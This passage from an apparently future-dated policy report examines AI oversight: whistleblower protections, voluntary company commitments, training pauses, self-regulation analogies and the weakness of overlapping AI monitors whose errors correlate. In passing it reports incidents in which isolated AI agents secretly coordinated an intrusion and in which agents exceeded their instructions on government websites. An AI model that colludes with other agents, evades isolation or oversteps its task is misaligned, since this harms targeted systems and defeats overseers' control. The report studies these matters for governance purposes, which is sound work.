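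Speaking out can be expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed refusing could cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI stopped using them and released former employees from them.

California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with it. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on their response. The law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger by chance may have to rely on weaker general laws. The public cannot yet judge how well the system works, because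 the attorney general's first annual summary of reports is due in 2027.

Open incident reporting does not require anyone to risk a job. Since 2020, the AI Incident Database has accepted reports of harm or near misses from anyone. Editors check the reports, group those about the same event, and publish them. By 2025 the database had more than 1,000 incidents, which researchers can search for patterns. But most entries come from news coverage, so the database covers little of what happens inside companies, and a rise in recorded incidents may only mean that journalists are paying more attention.

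American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system has received over two million reports. AI developers might report more near misses on similar terms, but a waiver should not cover serious harm or reckless conduct.

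### Oversight as a common skill

Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue that people throughout society should be able to oversee AI. Most people encounter AI in social media feeds, recommendations and public services, where no official overseer is present. Xie and Cullen want schools, professional courses and adult education to teach people to question what an AI system tells them, notice when it exceeds reasonable limits, and examine their own motives for using it. They argue that these skills would stay useful longer than technical rules, which need constant revision.

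The proposal is theoretical, and the flight experiments on automation bias suggest it would only partly work, since training did not help people notice problems that the computer had missed. A better-educated public might catch more fraud and false information and would probably make better use of assemblies and incident databases, but it still could not examine models that companies have not released.

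### Institutions for AI agents

Ostrom's ideas may also apply to groups of AI agents. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, starts from the July break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up tasks. Roughly 700 took part in the intrusion. Törnberg concludes that making each agent safe is not enough, because the rules under which agents interact also affect what they do together. He proposes seven principles:

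- Agents that benefit from shared work must contribute to it.
- Any agent with authority over others must keep a record of its decisions, and others must be able to appeal.
- Tasks that need different kinds of judgement stay separate, such as checking whether a result is correct and deciding whether it is important.
- Agents that assess the same work do so independently and, where possible, run on different models.
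- The system rewards agents for finding and correcting errors.
- People set the goals and the acceptable risks, while agents choose the methods.
- People watch how agents respond to the rules and revise them.

Several of these would be familiar to Ostrom's farmers, but agents differ from farmers in important ways. The person or organisation that runs an agent can copy or replace it, so a bad reputation may not deter the agent. Törnberg would therefore hold the operator responsible. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred of them may be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

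Researchers can test these principles more rigorously than Ostrom could test hers. They can give identical groups of agents the same tasks under different rules and compare the results, whereas no two villages are alike. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that applies five of the principles. For example, agents' operators must earn credits by reviewing other work before they can submit their own. He has not yet reported a comparison of different rules, and agents may find ways around them, such as by trading favourable reviews. Researchers could use such experiments to learn which rules keep agents within the limits people set, but people would still have to decide those limits.

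## Whether voluntary and partial agreements work

Citizens' assemblies can only advise governments, the White House accord has no legal force, and neither the United States nor China has signed the Paris Call. If arrangements like these change what developers do, the case for binding rules is weaker. Sacks and Zuckerberg expect each company to restrain itself when a model is dangerous, but *Pacing the Frontier*, backed by 1,386 employees by a later count, says that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. AI companies have been making public promises since 2023, and other industries for much longer, so there is now some evidence about how much promises change what companies do.

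### The White House promises of 2023

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight promises, and Apple joined them in 2024. The promises included searching their own models for dangerous flaws, guarding them against theft, and rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Companies faced no penalty for breaking a promise, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them.

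Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and searched for answers in material the companies had published. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

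The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The results for particular promises varied even more.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information about risks through such a forum | 7 of 16 |
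| Protect its models against theft, by at least one of three measures | 5 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 |

The first two cost a company almost nothing. Describing what a model can do also advertises it, and all 16 companies got credit for a forum because they had joined the same government-run consortium. Far fewer companies did things that take money or invite scrutiny. Cost does not explain everything, though, because no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would have been cheap.

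A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may protect its models well and keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed companies' behavior, because some companies would have done the same things anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices were already closer to what the White House wanted.

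### Safety policies that depend on rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise to governments, and four more joined later. Each promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework stating which risks it would regard as intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

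By the end of 2025, METR had counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. The 12 included all the leading American developers, so this is a better result than it sounds. But some met the promise only loosely. On the eve of the deadline, xAI published a draft that covered only future models. It promised a final version within three months but took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its word on transparency, which it denied.

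Companies have also rewritten their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly. A month later, shortly before releasing a model that required stronger security, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that this security had to stop. In February 2026 it dropped its best-known promise, not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The new policy also required regular risk reports, so it was not weaker in every respect.

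These companies have in effect described a stag hunt, in which each will be careful as long as the others are. This is reasonable if a company thinks it would otherwise lose its lead without making anyone safer. But if several frameworks make their promises conditional in this way, one careless developer can release all the others from theirs. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, although they may still rewrite them.

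### Ten weeks of the White House accord

The September 2026 accord improves on the 2023 promises in at least one way, by calling for independent audits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

By early December, two of the six companies had let in outside assessors on published terms. Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators before it signed the accord, so that promise was not a result of the accord. OpenAI presented its November agreements with four assessors as fulfilling the accord. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia do not seem to have announced anything similar. Ten weeks is a short time to negotiate access to a company's most valuable secrets, and some of these four may be negotiating in private. The accord sets no deadline for them to finish.

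### Companies that slowed down alone

The best evidence for self-restraint comes from companies that slowed down without any agreement. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it was holding back some frontier training and moving resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned run remained on hold. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that OpenAI had expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

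OpenAI halted training again in late September, after its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites during the summer. In one case, they found public information at the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

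OpenAI slowed down while it trailed Anthropic in revenue. It brought in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and some of its investors were already disappointed. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a company will never accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. But each halt followed trouble with OpenAI's own models, and some commenters on the August announcement suspected marketing. They pointed out that outsiders cannot distinguish a pause for safety from a training run that has gone badly.

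Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted them. The company:

- delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January
- paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve
- promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable
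- began moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months.

According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors may therefore think that a careful company loses less than it would in the race models. But one day's share price is weak evidence, especially because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend.

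### Why six weeks bought two or three days

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

The number is so small because pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, is only one part of the work. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods for the run that starts in January.

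The 14-day wait would achieve more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require delayed it by 126. During either wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he had said could greatly reduce the danger.

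The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says that this was too generous and that he should have written 85 instead of 50.

### What the estimate leaves out

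The AI Futures Project estimated when dangerous capabilities will arrive, but Anthropic's stated aim was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. A hundred people working on that for six weeks would do about eleven and a half years of work, some of which might otherwise have been done after the model existed. Nobody has published an estimate of how much danger this removes. The delay will have achieved much less if training begins in January regardless of what the safety staff have found by then.

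The estimate also leaves out the effect on rivals. Amodei believes that responsible practices spread by example, most effectively when the company setting the example is ahead. Mowshowitz objects that a leader's example pushes rivals to race for superintelligence as well as safety.

Embedded evaluators are the best test of Amodei's theory so far. Anthropic promised them in September, OpenAI followed two months later on narrower terms, and no other developer seems to have done so yet. Anthropic's example therefore led one rival to make a more limited promise, on a measure that does not slow any developer down.

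There is less evidence that one company's delay leads to another's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, was published on the same day as Amodei's essay and proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI had already halted training twice that year, so Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's example rather than the reverse.

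If every developer copied the training delay, postponing its next pretraining run by six weeks but carrying on with other research, dangerous capabilities would presumably arrive only a few days later. Setting an example could matter much more if it led to a stronger measure, such as a 60- or 90-day wait for the whole industry. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice for such a measure.

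### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two American industries began to police themselves after disasters in 1979 and 1984, with very different results.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. They believed that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry, which gave Joseph Rees the title of his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). About every two years, INPO staff and engineers from other companies spend a couple of weeks inspecting each plant, and INPO then grades it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shares every plant's grade at a meeting of the industry's chief executives.

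Operators face penalties besides embarrassment. Their mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. In Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the company changed course only after the Commission used that power. INPO had correctly criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

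In 2010 INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had gone from seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Not all of this improvement is due to INPO, because government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and plants earn more money when they shut down less often.

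In 1984, a gas leak from an American-owned pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Members promised to follow six codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. At first no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

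*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. Once the programme began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Over the same period, pollution across all the plants they studied fell by about 4% a year.

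However, the same two economists found in a companion study that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69%. The two results make sense together if companies keep the promises that also serve their own interests. An explosion destroys a company's equipment and kills its workers, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. AI developers similarly have more interest in stopping agents from damaging the company's own systems than in preventing harm that nobody could trace to the company.

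The association eventually required members to obtain certification from outside auditors, a requirement that took effect in the mid-2000s.

### Cooperation with and without punishment

Companies differ in too many ways for these comparisons to prove that sanctions caused the results. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested the effect of sanctions directly in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Students played in groups of four, and in each round every player received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including its contributor.

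A contributor therefore lost 0.6 of each token they put in, while the group as a whole gained. Each player ended the round with 32 tokens if all four contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed anything. If three contributed everything and one contributed nothing, the free-rider ended with 44 and the others with 24 each.

In half of the rounds, the players could see what each member had contributed and pay to reduce that person's earnings.

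| | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| The same four people in every round | 38% | 85% |
| New groups in every round | 19% | 58% |

Without punishment, contributions also fell from round to round. A related experiment by Urs Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) suggests why. About half of the participants were willing to contribute more if others did, while roughly three in ten contributed nothing regardless of what others did. When the willing contributors find that they are supporting free-riders, they cut back. AI companies' cooperation is conditional in the same way under the clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a rival does.

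Punishment does not help if it also falls on people who cooperate. When Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities around the world, participants in some cities punished generous contributors as well as free-riders, and contributions there hardly rose. A government that penalised a developer for honestly reporting a danger would make the same mistake.

The experiments used students playing for small sums, not frontier developers, and made punishment much easier than it would be for companies. Each player could see exactly what the others had contributed, whereas AI companies cannot see one another's safety work. Companies that jointly refused to deal with a careless rival might also break antitrust law.

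### Agreements that leave some countries out

An informal moratorium on nuclear testing lasted almost three years without inspectors, penalties or full membership. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in November 1958 without signing a treaty. France had not joined them and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 after preparing in secret, and the next month it set off the largest bomb in history.

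In 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It had no inspectors and no penalties, and France and China refused to join. Yet none of the three governments has tested a weapon in the atmosphere since. France stopped its atmospheric tests in 1974 and China in 1980.

The treaty lasted partly because a large explosion in the atmosphere is almost impossible to hide, and partly because the signatories gave up little. They already had large arsenals and could continue testing underground. The moratorium was more restrictive because it covered every kind of test, and a government could secretly prepare to break it.

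A promise not to release a model resembles the 1963 treaty, because everyone can see a release. A developer could secretly prepare to break a promise not to train a model or use one for research, so those promises are closer to the moratorium.

A partial agreement's effect also depends on what its members agree to do. Sharing incident reports helps the members even if a rival stays out, but holding back dangerous models only gains time until that rival catches up. This is the usual objection to slowing down without China.

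### What AI shares with the successful cases

Compared with the two industries, frontier AI looks like INPO in some respects and like the early years of Responsible Care in others.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside checks** | Peers inspect every plant | None required | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, by invitation |
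| **Cost of breaking a promise** | Higher premiums, pressure from other chief executives, and a regulator that can close the plant | Almost none | Bad publicity, and small fines under some laws |
| **Membership** | Every American operator | Members of one trade association | The leading American developers, but no Chinese ones |
| **Damage to others from one company's disaster** | Severe | Considerable | Probably severe |
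| **Competition for customers** | Very little | Strong | Very strong |

AI developers are few, and they have reason to fear that one company's disaster would ruin the rest. Governments could supply the outside checks and the penalties. Competition would be harder to change. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regulated local monopolies, so a company that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a less cautious competitor and could often recover the cost through its prices. An AI company that delays a model has no such protection. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations might therefore need stronger penalties than the original to work as well.

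The evidence so far favours those who want enforcement, at least for burdensome precautions that outsiders cannot see. But nobody has yet seen a frontier developer keep a clear, checkable promise while a rival overtook it, or break one because a rival was overtaking it. Anthropic's delay might provide such a case. Suppose its safety staff decide in January that the new model is not ready to train, and a competitor has just released a better one. If Anthropic waits, and its embedded evaluators confirm why, Zuckerberg's claim that each company can restrain itself will look much stronger. If it starts training anyway, or rewrites its conditions, that will support the employees' claim that no company can slow down alone.

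A fairer test of the accord would cover more than one company. Researchers could repeat the study by Wang and colleagues in late 2027, using evidence from outside evaluators as well as the companies' own publications. They could compare changes since 2026 among the accord's six signatories with changes among large developers that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon. New York's law will apply to the largest frontier developers whether or not they signed, so a difference between the two groups would be some evidence that the accord had an effect. If the signatories improved no faster than the others, or improved only on the promises that were easy to keep, the accord would look like the early version of Responsible Care.

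It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's example slows its rivals, because rivals may delay a release for many reasons and seldom announce when they begin training. Outsiders would need records of how each company used its computing power during the six weeks, the kind of check that Anthropic dropped from METR's study.

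## Whether shared responsibility leaves anyone accountable

The subscribers suing four AI companies accuse them of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. They are challenging a joint slowdown, but the same objection applies to any plan that shares oversight among several bodies. If a company's safety team, an outside evaluator, a state agency and an insurer all examine a model, each may do less because it relies on the others, and each can blame the others after an accident. Supporters of overlapping oversight expect one body to catch what another misses. Both effects can occur at once, and which is stronger depends on how the overseers divide the work and the blame.

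### The problem of many hands

If an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records, several parties may have contributed. The developer may have trained it to be persistent, a start-up may have given it access to the database, an evaluator may have tested an earlier version, and a hospital manager may have approved the purchase. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of case the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute to what a government does, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result.

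Thompson (2014) argued in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that blaming the whole organisation does not solve the problem of shared responsibility. Members still suffer many of the consequences, and they are treated as either all equally guilty or all excused. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers little, and the gesture often ends the search for anyone else who was responsible.

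Thompson advises describing the failure narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused the whole Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but particular supervisors ignored early warnings that key equipment might fail. An executive can also be at fault without having foreseen a subordinate's exact mistake, because some mistakes are so common that any competent manager should guard against them. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, are more optimistic still and think that claims of an unavoidable shortfall in individual responsibility are made too hastily.

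Thompson accepts that some of the harm will remain unaccounted for, since a great disaster can exceed anything the individuals involved did wrong. He therefore wants organisations to appoint overseers whose only job is to watch how the organisation works and get its defects fixed. This involves even more people, but if one of the overseers neglects the job, everyone will know whom to blame.

### Four overseers and one result

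Sharing responsibility also reduces effort before anything goes wrong. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström studied teams in which everyone can see the joint result but not how hard each member worked.

Suppose four overseers examine a model together and divide the value of the joint result equally. A thorough check costs an overseer $1 million and adds $2 million to that value.

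1. If all four are thorough, the result is worth $8 million. Each receives $2 million and has spent $1 million, so each gains $1 million.
2. If one skips its check, the result falls to $6 million and each receives $1.5 million. The one that skipped has lost $500,000 and saved $1 million.
3. The other three can reason the same way. If they do, nobody checks anything and nobody gains.

Each overseer bears the whole cost of its effort but receives only a quarter of what the effort adds. Unequal shares would not help. Since nobody can tell who skipped, a rule that deterred all four would have to cut each one's pay by at least $1 million whenever the result fell by $2 million. Those cuts total $4 million, but the team has only $2 million less to divide. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the general proof, in which members can vary their effort by small amounts. At the best level of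 effort, the last bit of effort costs exactly as much as it adds, so no division of the full result works, even for a team of two.

Holmström's remedy is to have an outsider who can take money out of the team. If a regulator fines every overseer $600,000 whenever the result falls below $8 million, an overseer that skips its check loses $1.1 million to save $1 million. The regulator does not need to know who skipped, and no one is fined if all four are thorough.

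The fine does not guarantee effort, though. An overseer that expects even one of the others to skip the work also expects to be fined anyway, so it may as well skip too. The fine has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the overseers still need a reason to trust one another to do the work.

A bigger difficulty is that the harsh penalty fails when the result also depends on chance, as VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains. Suppose the regulator can fine the overseers only after an accident, and accidents happen 30% of the time when all four are thorough and 50% of the time when one is not. To add the same $500,000 of deterrence, the fine must be $2.5 million. Even if all four were thorough, each would pay it 30% of the time, which would use up most of their gain. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that the remedy also generally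 fails if members dislike risk.

Joint and several liability is only a partial substitute for an outsider who makes each company bear the full loss, because a company that recovers the others' shares from them again bears only part of it.

### Whether a second check catches what the first one missed

The case for having several overseers is that a flaw must get past all of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of two checkers, one of which wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time. If the better checker goes wrong only where the other does too, the figure is 5%, and the second checker has added nothing. In general, the chance that both are wrong is

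*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors.

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Share of the better checker's errors that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other AI models. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.25 between pairs of models' written answers. Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. In one set-up, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. In another, shared errors rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than the difference between the two models.

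The problem may grow as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

Adding more models does not solve this problem. A panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* is equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. By that formula, the 21 AI judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still did better than any single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. Neither study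 was about dangerous models, but a developer that reports "twenty independent AI monitors" may have the equivalent of two or three.

### Whether more guards guard less

These calculations assume that each checker works as hard alongside others as it would alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this assumption after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that extra guards could make a site less secure. One event might defeat all of them, each might leave the work to the others, and managers who felt safer might take more risks.

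NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because engineers had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected that the error survived partly because there were so many reviewers. That is possible, but NASA's investigators also blamed misplaced confidence in a design inherited from an earlier spacecraft. Reviewers who all trusted that design could have worked hard and still missed the error.

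Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that everything depends on how much each guard slackens. Sagan had illustrated his argument with a guard who is 75% effective alone, and who loses 15 percentage points for every colleague. Bunn thought it more plausible that each colleague reduces a guard's effectiveness by a fixed proportion. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

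| Guards | Each loses 15 points per colleague | Each loses 15% per colleague | Each loses 5% per colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Nobody had public data on which column was right. Bunn added that being in a larger group can also make people braver, since guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. An evaluator that fears losing its access to a developer might likewise be more willing to publish an unfavorable finding if others are likely to confirm it.

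AI overseers can have a reason to do less even if each would bear the full penalty for a disaster. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, a $1 million check finds nine flaws in ten, and an overseer must pay $20 million if a flawed model gets through. An overseer working alone reduces its expected penalty from $2 million to $200,000 by checking, so it checks. If a colleague has already made the same check, its expected penalty is already only $200,000, and it saves money by skipping the check. But if the flaw would do $1 billion of damage to the public, the second check would prevent $9 million of expected harm, as long as the two overseers' errors were independent.

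The better rule is to penalise an overseer for missing a flaw, whether or not someone else caught it. The re-checks in the Gujarat experiment worked partly this way.

### Naming who must do what

Separate duties make it easier to judge each party's work. The EU's AI Act assigns such duties along the supply chain. For example, a start-up might use a large developer's general-purpose model to build a system for deciding which emergency patients a hospital sees first.

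| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | Tell the start-up what the model can and cannot do |
| Start-up that sells the system | Manage its risks, test it, make human oversight possible, and report serious incidents |
| Importer or distributor | Check that the required documents exist, and hold back a system that appears to break the rules |
| Hospital | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, keep records, and stop using the system if it appears dangerous |

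A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes over the seller's duties. After an accident, an investigator can therefore ask which party neglected which duty. But all four could do their jobs and still harm a patient, for instance if the start-up tested the system on adults and the hospital used it for children, which the instructions did not rule out. Thompson would make someone responsible for finding such gaps.

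Inside a company, the simplest design gives one person or committee the power to stop a release. The White House accord calls for board oversight, and OpenAI's board already has a safety committee that can delay a launch. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, explain why naming one person can work. In their model, a manager sees that a team has failed but not whose fault it was. The manager does not want to punish the innocent, so if the whole team is responsible, nobody is punished. The members know this, so none of them volunteers to organise the work. Naming one member as responsible solves the problem, but only if the manager cannot blame the others instead.

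That condition would be dangerous in an AI company, because a chief executive could escape responsibility by blaming a safety officer. But Li and Schnedler also found that if only one member can get the others to act, that member is responsible, whatever the formal titles. A safety officer whom the chief executive can overrule is likely to become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions the officer did not control.

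### Peer k-oversight

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, propose a way to have several overseers while keeping it clear who is to blame. They call a party responsible for a harm if, at some point in the process leading to it, that party could have guaranteed that no harm occurred, whatever the others did next. A process has *peer k-oversight* if at least *k* parties are responsible every time harm occurs.

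In their example, six factories take turns dumping one load of pollutant each into one of three lakes. Four loads in one lake kill its fish. One AI agent decides for factories 1 and 4, which can use lake A or B. A second decides for factories 2 and 5, which can use lake B or C, and a third decides for factories 3 and 6, which can use lake A or C.

If each lake has one load after the first three, the fish are safe, because the remaining factories can add at most two more to any lake. Otherwise, one lake has two loads, and its fish will die only if the two remaining factories that can reach it both use it. Different agents control those two factories, and either could save the fish by choosing another lake, so if the fish die, both agents are responsible.

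Mohsen and Naumov's main theorem is that if any division of the decisions achieves *k*-oversight, then some division among just *k* parties does too. Here, two agents are enough if one controls the first three factories and the other controls the last three, because each can guarantee the fishes' survival by putting one load in each lake. They also give an efficient method for finding such a division or showing that none exists.

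An AI company could require both its safety officer and an outside evaluator to approve each release. Either could then block a harmful model, so both would be responsible if one were released. A third body that could only give advice would not share that responsibility, because it could not block the release, though it might still notice a danger.

This design can leave nobody responsible when the overseers are too cautious. If the officer refuses to release a useful medical model, the evaluator cannot reverse the decision, and the officer could not have guaranteed the release either, because the evaluator might have refused later. Naumov and Tao (2025) proved in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* that, when everyone can see every earlier move, somebody is always responsible for a yes-or-no decision only if the parties in effect choose one person to make it. A company must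 therefore choose between letting two people each block a harmful release and making one person responsible for every decision.

The theorem also assumes that the parties know which choices lead to harm. An evaluator who can block a release but cannot recognise a dangerous model would meet the definition of responsible but would not protect anyone.

### What investigations would have to show

Most accident reports would not settle whether sharing oversight helps. The 9/11 Commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and its report used phrases such as "information was not shared". Thompson complained that a reader could not tell who had failed to share it, or which office to redesign. Under California's SB 53, developers are asked to describe a serious AI incident, but not to list who checked the model beforehand.

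A useful investigation would establish:

- who could have prevented the harm, and at what point
- whether each overseer did its own check, and whether it did less because it expected others to do more
- whether the overseers relied on the same records, tests or AI models.

The remedy depends on why oversight failed. If nobody could have stopped the release, somebody needs the power to do so. If the overseers made less effort, there should be fewer of them, or each should face a separate penalty. If they all trusted the same faulty record, they need different sources of information. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses a deficiency at a plant, it already adjusts its estimate of the chance that the same fault could have disabled every backup, which is often a large part of the danger.

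Investigators would also need to study near misses, because an accident happens only when every overseer fails. If a second evaluator catches 50 dangerous flaws that the first missed, and both miss a 51st, investigators who study only accidents would conclude that the second evaluator was useless.

An experiment could measure slackening more directly. Bunn suggested using the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, but guards know when those are happening and try harder. An AI developer could also use planted flaws, telling some evaluators that they are working alone and others that a colleague will check the same model. Suppose evaluators who think they are alone find 90% of the flaws. If those who expect a colleague each find 70%, two of them with independent errors would together find 91%, barely more than one evaluator working alone. If they each find less than about 68%, the pair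 would do worse than a single evaluator.
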